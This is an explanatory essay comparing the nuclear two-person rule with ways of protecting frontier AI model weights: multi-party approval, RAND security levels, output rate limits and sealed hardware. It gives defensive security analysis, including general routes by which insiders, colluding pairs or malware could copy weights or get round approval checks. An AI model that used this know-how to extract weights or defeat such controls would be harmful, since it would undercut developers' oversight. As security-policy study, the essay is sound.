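# Applying the nuclear two-person rule to frontier AI model weights

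## The nuclear two-person rule and what it would guard at an AI company

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a critical object or to act on it alone. The United States applies it to nuclear weapons. A proposal in AI security would apply the same rule to AI company staff who handle the weights of frontier models, the models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

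### How the nuclear rule works

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. They must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task, so a guard who cannot tell a routine wiring check from sabotage does not count as the second person.

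The U.S. Air Force's (2020) general instruction on nuclear safety and control sets out who may serve on a two-person team. Each member must be certified as reliable, trained in nuclear safety, familiar with the task's safety requirements, able to spot a wrong act promptly, and assigned to the task. The team works in a "no-lone zone", an area where nobody may be alone. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside. An unqualified visitor may enter only for a specific task and only with a full two-person team as escort. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act at once to stop it, then report it.

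A violation occurs whenever a lone person in the zone has the chance to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if nothing happens, and the others must report it. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached either one. For example, a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone. The rule still applies during war exercises, but not during real emergencies.

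The rule relies on seals and locks where constant watching is impractical. A two-person team fixes numbered seals to the launch equipment, and a team inspects them at every crew change. If all the seals on an item are broken or in doubt, two people must stay with the item until they have restored the seals. During some maintenance work, one qualified person may watch the door of a launch control center alone, but only after the team has removed the critical components and secured the entrance with two combination locks. No one person may know both combinations.

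The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the two-person concept as a way to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" commit a wrong act. By 2020 the stated aim was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Air Force may not have meant much by the change, but the later wording better fits a rule that depends on witnesses.

### From the order to the launch

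The rule is most familiar from the crews of the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile. *Only the best come north* (Phippen, 2023) describes pairs of officers who work 24-hour shifts in 45 underground control centers, which together control 400 missiles. One officer in a pair may sleep, but U.S. Air Force rules require both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the container holding the sealed authenticators (the codes for checking an order) is unlocked, whenever the blast door is not secured, and whenever anyone else is in the room, with a narrow exception for certain commanders.

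Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order reaches the crew as a coded message. The two officers open a safe that has two locks so that neither can open it alone (shown in a 2015 photograph in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life*). They compare the message's code with the one in the safe, and both must accept the order as authentic before either starts a command to enable or launch a missile.

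In the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an account of the retired Delta One control center, the commander called out the code letter by letter and the deputy repeated it. Each officer then turned a key. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. The current equipment has one key and three "cooperative" switches that the crew must turn simultaneously, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*.

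All this produces one launch vote, and a launch normally requires two votes from separate crews. If only one crew votes, the safety rules require a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other control centers time to notice the command and block it. At least two centers must ordinarily be able to monitor and block each missile. If one center could send a launch command that no other center could stop, crews must lock that missile's safety switch or install its safing pins.

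The second crew also guards against refusal. As Wiese explains, several crews together can override one that tries to obstruct an authorized launch. The procedure thus guards against crews launching without the President's order and against crews blocking that order, but it does not require a second person to approve the President's decision.

### What the rule rests on

The two-person rule relies on each person watching the other, so it fails if the two conspire or are both unfit for the job. U.S. Air Force doctrine accordingly lists the two-person concept alongside personnel screening and code locks on the weapons.

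The screening scheme is the Personnel Reliability Program. Its stated purpose includes protection against insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it by choice, under pressure or because they were deceived. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), missile crew members hold "critical" positions, which require the more demanding background investigation and eligibility for Top Secret information. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the certifying official, usually the unit commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates must take a drug test within 30 duty days of their first certification, and military members take another every calendar year.

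Evaluation continues after certification. Members must report medical treatment that may affect their own reliability and must report colleagues whose behavior or circumstances raise doubts. If a doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair someone's judgment, the commander must be told immediately. The commander can suspend a person from nuclear duties without starting to revoke their certification, and the program does not treat removal as punishment, which presumably makes honest reporting easier.

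Screening also determines who may work together. The Air Force can give a person interim certification for a critical position before the full investigation is complete, but it may not pair two people with interim certification, so at least one member of every team has passed the whole process.

Code locks make a weapon harder to use if people get hold of it anyway. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) covers several kinds. A permissive action link is a device in the warhead or weapon system that blocks the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. Strategic bombers carry a separate code system for their bombs and cruise missiles, and intercontinental missiles have one that requires codes before launch. Some warheads can also disable themselves when they detect tampering. The department says the coded devices "delay" unauthorized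 use, which is a weaker claim than preventing it. Still, two guards who conspired to take a warhead could not readily set it off.

### What model weights are and who handles them

In its 2024 policy, the Department of Defense rewrote one of its four nuclear surety standards to cover unauthorized access "by physical or digital means". Digital access is the main worry with model weights.

A large language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a very long series of steps. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds by. Training gradually adjusts them until the output is useful, and the final weights are saved as a set of files. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. RAND said this size helps defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or prevent.

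The files are worth stealing because they contain the results of expensive training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the calculation), which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights. Filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers don't apply to a stolen copy. If the model was trained to refuse some requests, the copy will refuse them too, but whoever has the files can remove that behavior with further training.

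The developer also can't get a stolen copy back. A missing warhead leaves an empty place in the bunker, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so the developer may not learn of the theft for months. Anyone with a copy can make more that are just as good, and an unencrypted copy has no equivalent of a permissive action link. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

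Several kinds of staff come near these files in the ordinary course of work:

- Training engineers run the jobs that produce the weights. Such a job saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, at intervals, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of computation.
- Researchers train variants of a finished model, test it for dangerous abilities, and examine or alter its internal workings.
- Deployment engineers convert the weights into more compact formats and load them onto the servers that answer customers, often in more than one data center.
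- Infrastructure staff look after storage, networks and user accounts. They may have no interest in the model at all, yet an administrator's privileges can reach every copy of it.

Programs read the weights far more often than people do. An engineer who can change the program that loads a model may be able to make it send the files elsewhere without opening them. A two-person rule that covered only people who open the files would not apply to that engineer.

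People can also use a model without being able to read or copy its weights, as they do when they type questions into a chat window. RAND observed that most uses do not need "flexible read access to the full weights" and could instead go through interfaces that resist copying. The number of employees a two-person rule would burden depends heavily on how far a company has already moved to such interfaces.

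### Four things the rule can mean for weights

People who call for a two-person rule on weights may mean quite different controls. The Minuteman system contains a version of each.

Two-person presence applies the nuclear rule literally. For example, a technician replacing a failed drive in a server that holds weights enters the room only with a colleague who understands the job, watches every step and can intervene. This is the only form of the rule in which the second person watches the act as it happens. It is also the most demanding form for that person, because typed commands go by quickly and a harmful one can look routine.

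A company might encrypt a stored copy of its weights and split the decryption key into two shares, one for the head of security and one for the head of research. Let the key *K* be a string of bits, and let *R* be a random string of the same length. One person receives *R* and the other receives *K* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Combining the shares gives *R* ⊕ (*K* ⊕ *R*) = *K*. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key except its length. Other schemes let any two of five holders, for example, rebuild the key. The missile force applies the same principle when it forbids any individual or courier team to hold a combination of codes that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. A split key protects the weights only until they are decrypted. After that, whoever controls the machine that decrypted them may be able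 to copy them.

Multi-party authorization is a software form of the two-person rule in which at least one other person must approve a request for access or a change to a system before it takes effect. For example, a researcher asks to read a model's weights for an eight-hour experiment, a colleague approves the request, and the researcher then works alone. An engineer's change to the program that loads the model can also require approval. Similarly, missile maintenance crews need approval from the maintenance group commander or someone higher before they work in an opened launch facility after sunset. The approver judges a description of the work, so an insider with a plausible project can describe it truthfully and do something else once inside.

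Under delayed review, an action doesn't need a second person's approval but goes ahead after a waiting period unless someone objects. For example, when an engineer schedules the transfer of a full set of weights to a new data center, the system notifies the security team and waits 24 hours before starting the transfer. The 30-minute timer on a lone launch vote works the same way. Delay suits rare, planned operations but would frustrate a researcher who needs access ten times a day.

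The forms also fail differently when the second person is not paying attention. With a split key or a request for approval, the work cannot proceed until a colleague responds, so the colleague is tempted to approve without reading. The act goes through if a companion in the server room is distracted or a security team ignores its notifications.

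## The case for requiring a second person

The main argument for requiring a second person is that a thief who needs two insiders is much less likely to find them than a thief who needs one. This argument is stronger for model weights than for most secrets because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A log of who opened which file may identify the culprit, but only after the weights have been stolen.

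### How much a second person could help

Suppose 50 people can copy a company's weights, and each has a 0.5% chance of helping a thief in a given year, knowingly or not. These figures are illustrative, and the 0.5% is assumed rather than estimated. The chance that at least one person helps is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22.2%. The chance that exactly one does is 50 × 0.005 × 0.995⁴⁹, or about 19.6%, which leaves about 2.6% for two or more. If every copy needs two people's consent and honest colleagues always refuse a bad request, the yearly risk of theft falls from about 22.2% to 2.6%.

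| People with access | At least one would help a thief | At least two would | Theft succeeds if an honest approver passes half of bad requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% | 5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% | 24% |

A company gains most by requiring a second person and also shortening the list of people with access, because the chance that the list includes two people who would steal the weights together grows roughly with the square of its length. Cutting the list from 50 people to 20 lowers the risk from a lone insider to about 40% of what it was, and the risk from a pair to about 16%.

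The last column shows how much the risk depends on the approver's attention. If honest approvers approve half of the bad requests, a lone insider succeeds half the time, and the risk with 50 people rises from 2.6% to about 12%. That is higher than the 9.5% risk with only 20 people on the list and no approver. If an insider can try a second colleague after a refusal, the risk rises to about 17%, so a refusal needs to trigger a report.

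The calculation's weakest assumption is that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. A spy agency that has recruited one engineer can use that engineer to find another, and a round of layoffs can embitter a whole team. If a lone insider recruited a colleague one time in ten, the 2.6% would become about 4.6%.

In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that two guilty people know about each other and can choose to work together. If they don't know about each other, and the system picks the approver at random from the other 49 people, the annual chance that a bad request reaches a second guilty person is about one in 800, assuming one request per insider. Random assignment requires few extra resources, but the approver may not understand the work.

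### How likely an insider is

RAND, an American research organization, came closest to putting numbers on the threat. Its team listed 38 ways to steal weights and interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, six worked in the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops.

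A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores for three ways of getting at staff were:

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Bribery or persuasion | Extortion | Planting a job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
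| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leading state agencies, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Top state agencies, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

So the experts thought that a well-funded criminal group would probably succeed if it tried to bribe or persuade somebody. There are reasons to discount this a little. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in its class, and the third class includes insiders, which may explain part of the jump from 1 to 4. The experts differed widely on recruitment and extortion, although they generally agreed that insiders were a significant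 risk.

The scores describe a whole operation and the 0.5% describes one employee, so the two are hard to compare. Still, suppose an operation had a 70% chance of finding at least one accomplice among 50 people with access. Each person would then have about a 2.4% chance of being an accomplice, and the chance of finding at least two would be about 33%. Requiring a second person would roughly halve the risk, a much smaller benefit than in the first example. With the same 2.4% and only 20 people, the chance of finding at least two would be about 8%. A second person therefore helps most against a determined state when few people have access.

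Recruiting an employee is also easier than it sounds because, as RAND explained, a spy doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government and can fit the story to the target. The spy might pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down when approaching an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. Another employee might accept money to try out a "great new demo product" without seeing it as a bribe.

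The companies appear to take state espionage seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. The article also cited the chief executive of Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

### Stolen accounts and honest mistakes

A second person can also stop outsiders. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can send requests in that engineer's name, but under multi-party authorization someone else still has to approve them. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Independence matters here too, since the same malware may infect both the requester's laptop and the approver's.

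Perhaps the strongest argument for the rule is that it can protect against employees being deceived. An engineer who believes a false story may describe the request openly, and a colleague who hasn't heard the story can ask why an outside "research partner" needs a copy of the weights. A deliberate thief would be harder to catch this way because they would prepare a better explanation.

A second person could also catch mistakes, which RAND counted as a large part of insider risk. In one of its examples, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave permission to more files than intended. A frontier model of the time would have taken up less space than that. A second engineer who checked the token's permissions before its release might have noticed the error, even without suspecting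 the first engineer of anything.

RAND cited a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Advocates can fairly argue that requiring a second person would make it someone's job to notice such behavior, rather than leaving it to chance. But the study doesn't show that approvers are good at spotting a harmful command, which is different from noticing that a colleague seems troubled.

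### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND defines security levels for model weights that range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level corresponds to one of the five attacker classes and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

The first multi-person measures come at SL3, which is also the first level designed to stop insiders:

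- At least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, such as the program through which researchers reach the weights.
- Several people, including a key executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy of the full weights. They also fix the number of copies in advance.
- Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they take effect, and nobody keeps access permanently.
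- No more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies.

If the engineer who writes a code change doesn't count as one of its two approvers, a thief needs two accomplices. In the first example, with 50 people at 0.5% each, the chance of three guilty people is about 0.2%. If each honest approver independently passes half of the bad requests, the risk is about 6%, half the risk with one approver. But the second approver may simply trust the first, in which case the extra signature adds little protection.

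RAND called it critical that nobody can bypass code approval, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Systems with multi-party authorization commonly keep an emergency route that skips approval, so engineers can fix an outage at night. The nuclear rule also has an exception for real emergencies, but an insider at an AI company may be able to cause the outage that opens the emergency route.

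Some of the experts wanted the caps to allow far fewer people access, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. SL3 does not require a second person to be present, so an engineer on the isolated network may work alone with the weights.

SL4 requires guards and electronic systems to ensure that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can physically reach the weights without further approval or validation. This is stricter than a simple two-person rule, which would let in two people who were conspiring.

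Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that several people have time to see and block them. RAND intended the delay to counter one attacker who controls several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a change overnight.

At SL4, RAND also borrows directly from nuclear practice. It wants people with direct access to the weights to go through a program equivalent to the Personnel Reliability Program, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. Screening makes the second person more valuable. If it halved each person's chance in the first example to 0.25%, the risk from a lone insider would fall by about half, to 12%, but the risk from a pair would fall by nearly three-quarters, from 2.6% to 0.7%.

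SL5 is the only level at which nobody may interact with the system alone. Even authorized staff must have other trusted, authorized people with them, and several people must approve any information that leaves the isolated network. This is close to two-person presence, but RAND did not add the Air Force's condition that the companion understand the task, so a company could comply by sending a trusted colleague who doesn't understand the commands being run.

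RAND does not call any of these measures a two-person rule or conclude that every frontier developer must adopt them. The levels describe what a company probably needs to stop a given class of attacker, but RAND does not specify which attackers a company should stop. In 2024, it considered SL5 unachievable for the time being and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

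### Who made the comparison and who adopted the practice

A year earlier, Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, had argued in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that "two-party control" was necessary to secure advanced AI. It pointed to vaults that open only with two people's keys and to review practices in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance, but did not mention nuclear weapons. The explicit comparison with nuclear custody comes mainly from posts on internet forums.

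Anthropic proposed multi-party authorization, under which nobody would have standing access to critical systems. Each request for access would need a business reason, and the access would expire. The company wanted this arrangement for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, not only for the files that hold the weights.

Anthropic said that major technology companies already used such controls widely against advanced attackers and insiders, and that even young AI companies without large budgets could adopt them. It conceded that security can interfere with productivity but thought companies could limit the effect. It also suggested that governments make the controls a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers, since a rule for the few large cloud providers would reach most developers. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its own plans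 as the sensible standard, but the comparison with existing practice at least suggests that the approval step is affordable. The comparison is much weaker evidence of what it would cost to put two qualified people in a room for every piece of work.

Anthropic had put the idea into practice by May 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It described two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. It did not explain in the announcement who could approve a request or what the approver had to check. Judging by the illustration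 above, these details could matter more than whether the step exists.

### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the report.

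*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gave more of the newspaper's account. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they could do much more and the government should require them to. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

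That objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't easily tell whether approvers read the requests they approve. But Faisal relates that Anthropic itself, in an August 2026 risk report, described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

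Advocates of requiring a second person see the ratings as showing how far practice lags behind the threat they worry about. The ratings don't show that either company lacks multi-party authorization, since a company could miss SL3 on any of dozens of other measures. Anthropic had reported the approval step a year and a half earlier. The rule that nobody may work alone with the system comes two levels higher, at SL5.

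## The case for restricting the systems instead

Someone can accept that a lone insider is dangerous and still think that adding a second person is the wrong remedy. If two people together can copy the weights, the company still depends on at least one of them being honest and alert. The alternative is to build systems that prevent anyone from copying the weights, whether alone or with others.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, director of the RAND center behind the 2024 report, doubted that any chief executive could be even 98% sure of each of 50 employees. If one could, and all 50 had permission to read the weights, the chance of a leak would still be almost two-thirds. Requiring two of them to act together would cut it to about 26%, again assuming independence and alert approvers. That is a large improvement, but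 still a high risk for weights that Nevo valued at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### What a second person costs

Suppose 50 researchers each make ten requests a week for access to the weights, and a colleague spends five minutes reviewing each one. Reviewing takes about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job. If each researcher instead works with the weights for 20 hours a week and needs a companion throughout, the companions spend 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time jobs. If the researchers accompany one another, the team loses half its working time. Hiring guards as companions wouldn't help if the company also adopts the Air Force's condition that the second person understand the task.

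The 42 hours don't include waiting time. If each request sat for half an hour before a colleague answered it, the researchers would wait a combined 250 hours a week, though they could do other work in the meantime. A rota of approvers or letting one approval cover a whole day would shorten the wait.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Their estimates of the benefits varied as much as those of the costs. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the company cut access to the "low tens" of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The most optimistic experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and the most pessimistic thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Under either view, a company has little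 reason to pay for constant companions, which RAND introduces only at SL5.

Advocates of the two-person rule can reply that a company needs a second person present only for the most dangerous work. If five people rather than 50 needed direct access to the weights, accompanying them would take 100 hours a week instead of 1,000. But the other 45 would need another way to do their jobs, and RAND thought better interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

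### Interfaces that never hand over the weights

A restricted interface lets people use a model's weights without reading them or receiving the files. Customers send text and get back the model's output. For researchers who train variants of a model, RAND suggested two narrow operations. One accepts numerical inputs and returns the results from the model's last layer. The other accepts gradients (the signals that show how to adjust a model during training) for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

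Such an interface has to block indirect ways of copying the weights as well as direct ones. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. Researchers also often write their own loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors in training, and RAND warned that an engineer could easily use an arbitrary loss function to extract the weights.

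These restrictions reduce productivity too. RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging or for studying a model's internal workings, would fail its test because they give full access to the weights. A company would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room.

In an isolated room, engineers can run any code on the weights and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. The method relies on people being able to take very little away in their heads or on paper. At 3,000 characters a page, 100 GB would fill about 33 million pages. RAND thought the approach promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale, and it expected hidden digital devices to become harder to keep out. A second person could help, because someone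 alone in the room has more opportunity to attach a smuggled drive.

Advocates of requiring a second person also point out that somebody has to maintain the interface, so changes to its code still need RAND's two approvals. This is much less work than approving every use. In the example above, colleagues would review perhaps ten code changes a week instead of 500 access requests.

### Output rate limits

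An output rate limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying them would take too long to be useful. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. The limit therefore works against a bribed employee, a hacker and a program that nobody is watching.

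In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers can run any code on a 1 TB model, but each may take out only 1 GB of data a month. At most 50 accounts receive this quota. RAND also suggested limits on total output, such as 1% of the model's size per year for this kind of access at SL3, or 5% for all network connections at SL4. The table shows how long a thief would need if they used the whole allowance to steal weights.

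| Limit on output | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| Two accounts, 1 GB a month each | 42 years | 4 years |
| Fifty accounts, 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1% of the model per year in total | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the model per year in total | 20 years | 2 years |

The last column matters because RAND advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size. A thief can copy each weight using only 4 bits and still have a model that works fairly well. Many models also use only some of their parts for any given input, so RAND thought that perhaps a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. Together, these shortcuts would reduce a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight to about 63 GB, so the useful part may be even smaller than a tenth.

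Two conspirators can defeat a two-person rule. Under personal quotas, they would need about four years to copy even 100 GB, by which time the model would probably be outdated. But an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months, so large-scale collusion and malware that spreads through a team remain threats. Fifty full quotas total 600 GB a year, 60 times what the 1% limit would allow, so a company that relies on quotas also needs a limit on the total.

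RAND reported a "heated debate" about these limits. Some experts thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. The two sides may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of plain text, far more than a researcher could read in a month. But if a model represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer, a researcher who exports those numbers from one layer will use up the gigabyte after 50,000 tokens.

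Serving the public is harder still. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or some 400 tokens at four bytes each. That is enough for only about 40 customers at a time if each receives ten tokens a second. A company could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but a thief might then combine data from several of them. RAND said that setting the right threshold needed more research.

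Compression could help because text shrinks much more than weights do. If a company compresses its answers before sending them, it can serve the same customers under a tighter limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would send it questions, receive answers of only a few bits, and write the full text for the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends letting a server send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so that a program inside the server can't send the weights out unprompted.

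Anthropic adopted output rate limits alongside two-party authorization, so at least one leading developer did not treat them as substitutes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the limits as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls. The company expected its first implementation of the new safeguards as a whole to be imperfect.

### Hardware that keeps the weights sealed

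Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware, so even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step for securing weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

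RAND set conditions for using confidential computing. The protected hardware must create the encryption key and never release it, run only audited, signed code, and output nothing except the model's response. It must also resist physical attacks, which the graphics processors of the time did not.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identified gaps in March 2026. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, memory protection and code checks depended on a separate protected area in the computer's central processor. Manufacturers' security claims for commercial chips did not cover physical attacks. Current systems also could not stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security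 features take years to develop and that companies must ask for them before manufacturers finish a chip's design.

A more recent product applies confidential computing to weights that leave the developer's servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported in September that the company OPAQUE had released the Weight Custody Manifest as a preview for software developers. The weights stay encrypted until a customer's machine proves that its hardware and software meet conditions the developer has signed. A separate service checks the proof and releases the decryption key to that machine. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

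OPAQUE said it had run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 processor and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it uses artificial evidence and a placeholder key in an ordinary program, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. The system also can't distinguish an authorized key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. It addresses a different problem from the one posed by the lone researcher at an AI company. Someone at the company still has to sign the conditions, and a dishonest signer could approve a machine that a thief controls, so requiring a second signature would be useful here too.

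RAND's most ambitious proposal was a sealed device that would hold the weights and perform only a few fixed operations. Banks and internet authorities already rely on hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use secret keys without revealing them. An equivalent for AI would run and fine-tune a model, but no individual or group could make it output the weights. In its report, RAND called this "far more robust than other approaches".

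It reported no known example of such a device in 2024. Designers would have to decide how to copy weights between devices when demand grows and how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from many answers or gradients. Initial training might also have to happen on an isolated network before the weights are moved into the device. People could still reach the weights before that transfer, so requiring a second person would be useful until then.

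### What a rule on weights leaves exposed

Weights are also only part of what a rival might want to steal. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They noted that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of it takes only a few sentences to explain, and participants in the team's workshop said even a transformative idea could leak in a conversation at a party.

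A stolen idea can improve several generations of models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights work without further research. A state with its own large data centers might therefore prefer the idea, while a criminal group would get more from the weights. The two-person rule is mainly meant to stop someone from running a dangerous model without safeguards, and protecting the weights does that more directly than protecting ideas.

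The objection applies at least as strongly to restricted systems. An output rate limit that stops 100 GB from leaving won't stop a technique that fits in an email. For the most sensitive insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list access by pairs or teams among the measures needed against leading state agencies. They also list compulsory vacations and job rotation, which give colleagues a chance to notice irregularities. But they mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that no insider has all of it, since a second person can't prevent a colleague from remembering what they have both read.

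Their experts disagreed about costs in much the same way as the experts on weights. They generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive, but differed over whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular company.

### Using both

The SL5 draft would combine the two approaches. It puts the weights in isolated parts of the network called "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. To save capacity, a company might remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out. Anything too large for the limit must leave on encrypted physical media.

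Two people must also approve critical operations on the protected models, and at least one must hold the company's highest internal clearance. Thiergart and colleagues thought this especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. The approvals and the output limit complement each other because the limit restricts what a dishonest pair can send over the network, and the approvals protect the keys and the large transfers that bypass the limit.

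The combination would be expensive. Training one model across several data centers might become impossible, because the enclaves could not exchange enough data over a network. The output limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. The task force hopes to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a company that wants protection sooner has to rely on less complete restrictions and on approvals.

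The draft also requires two authorized people to be in the secure areas at all times. This could take far fewer hours than the 1,000 a week in the earlier example, since colleagues working on their own tasks in the same room might satisfy the requirement. But they might not watch each other's screens, so the protection would be weaker than under the nuclear rule.

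## Where the two sides part and what the record shows

Advocates of requiring a second person expect colleagues to check each other, while advocates of restricted systems doubt they will. Nuclear sites, banks and intelligence agencies have relied on such checks for decades, so there is some evidence of how these checks fail.

### Is the second person an independent check?

The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how, in 2004, thieves dressed as policemen went to two managers' homes, kidnapped their families and forced both managers to help them take £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. The two-person vault meant the thieves had to threaten two families instead of one. Screening can't prevent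 this, because honest people will also act to protect their families.

Pairs can also conspire without being coerced. In 1998, a group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. This figure doesn't measure a lone insider's chance of finding a partner, because many of the thieves probably didn't need one and the database can't include people who gave up because they needed one.

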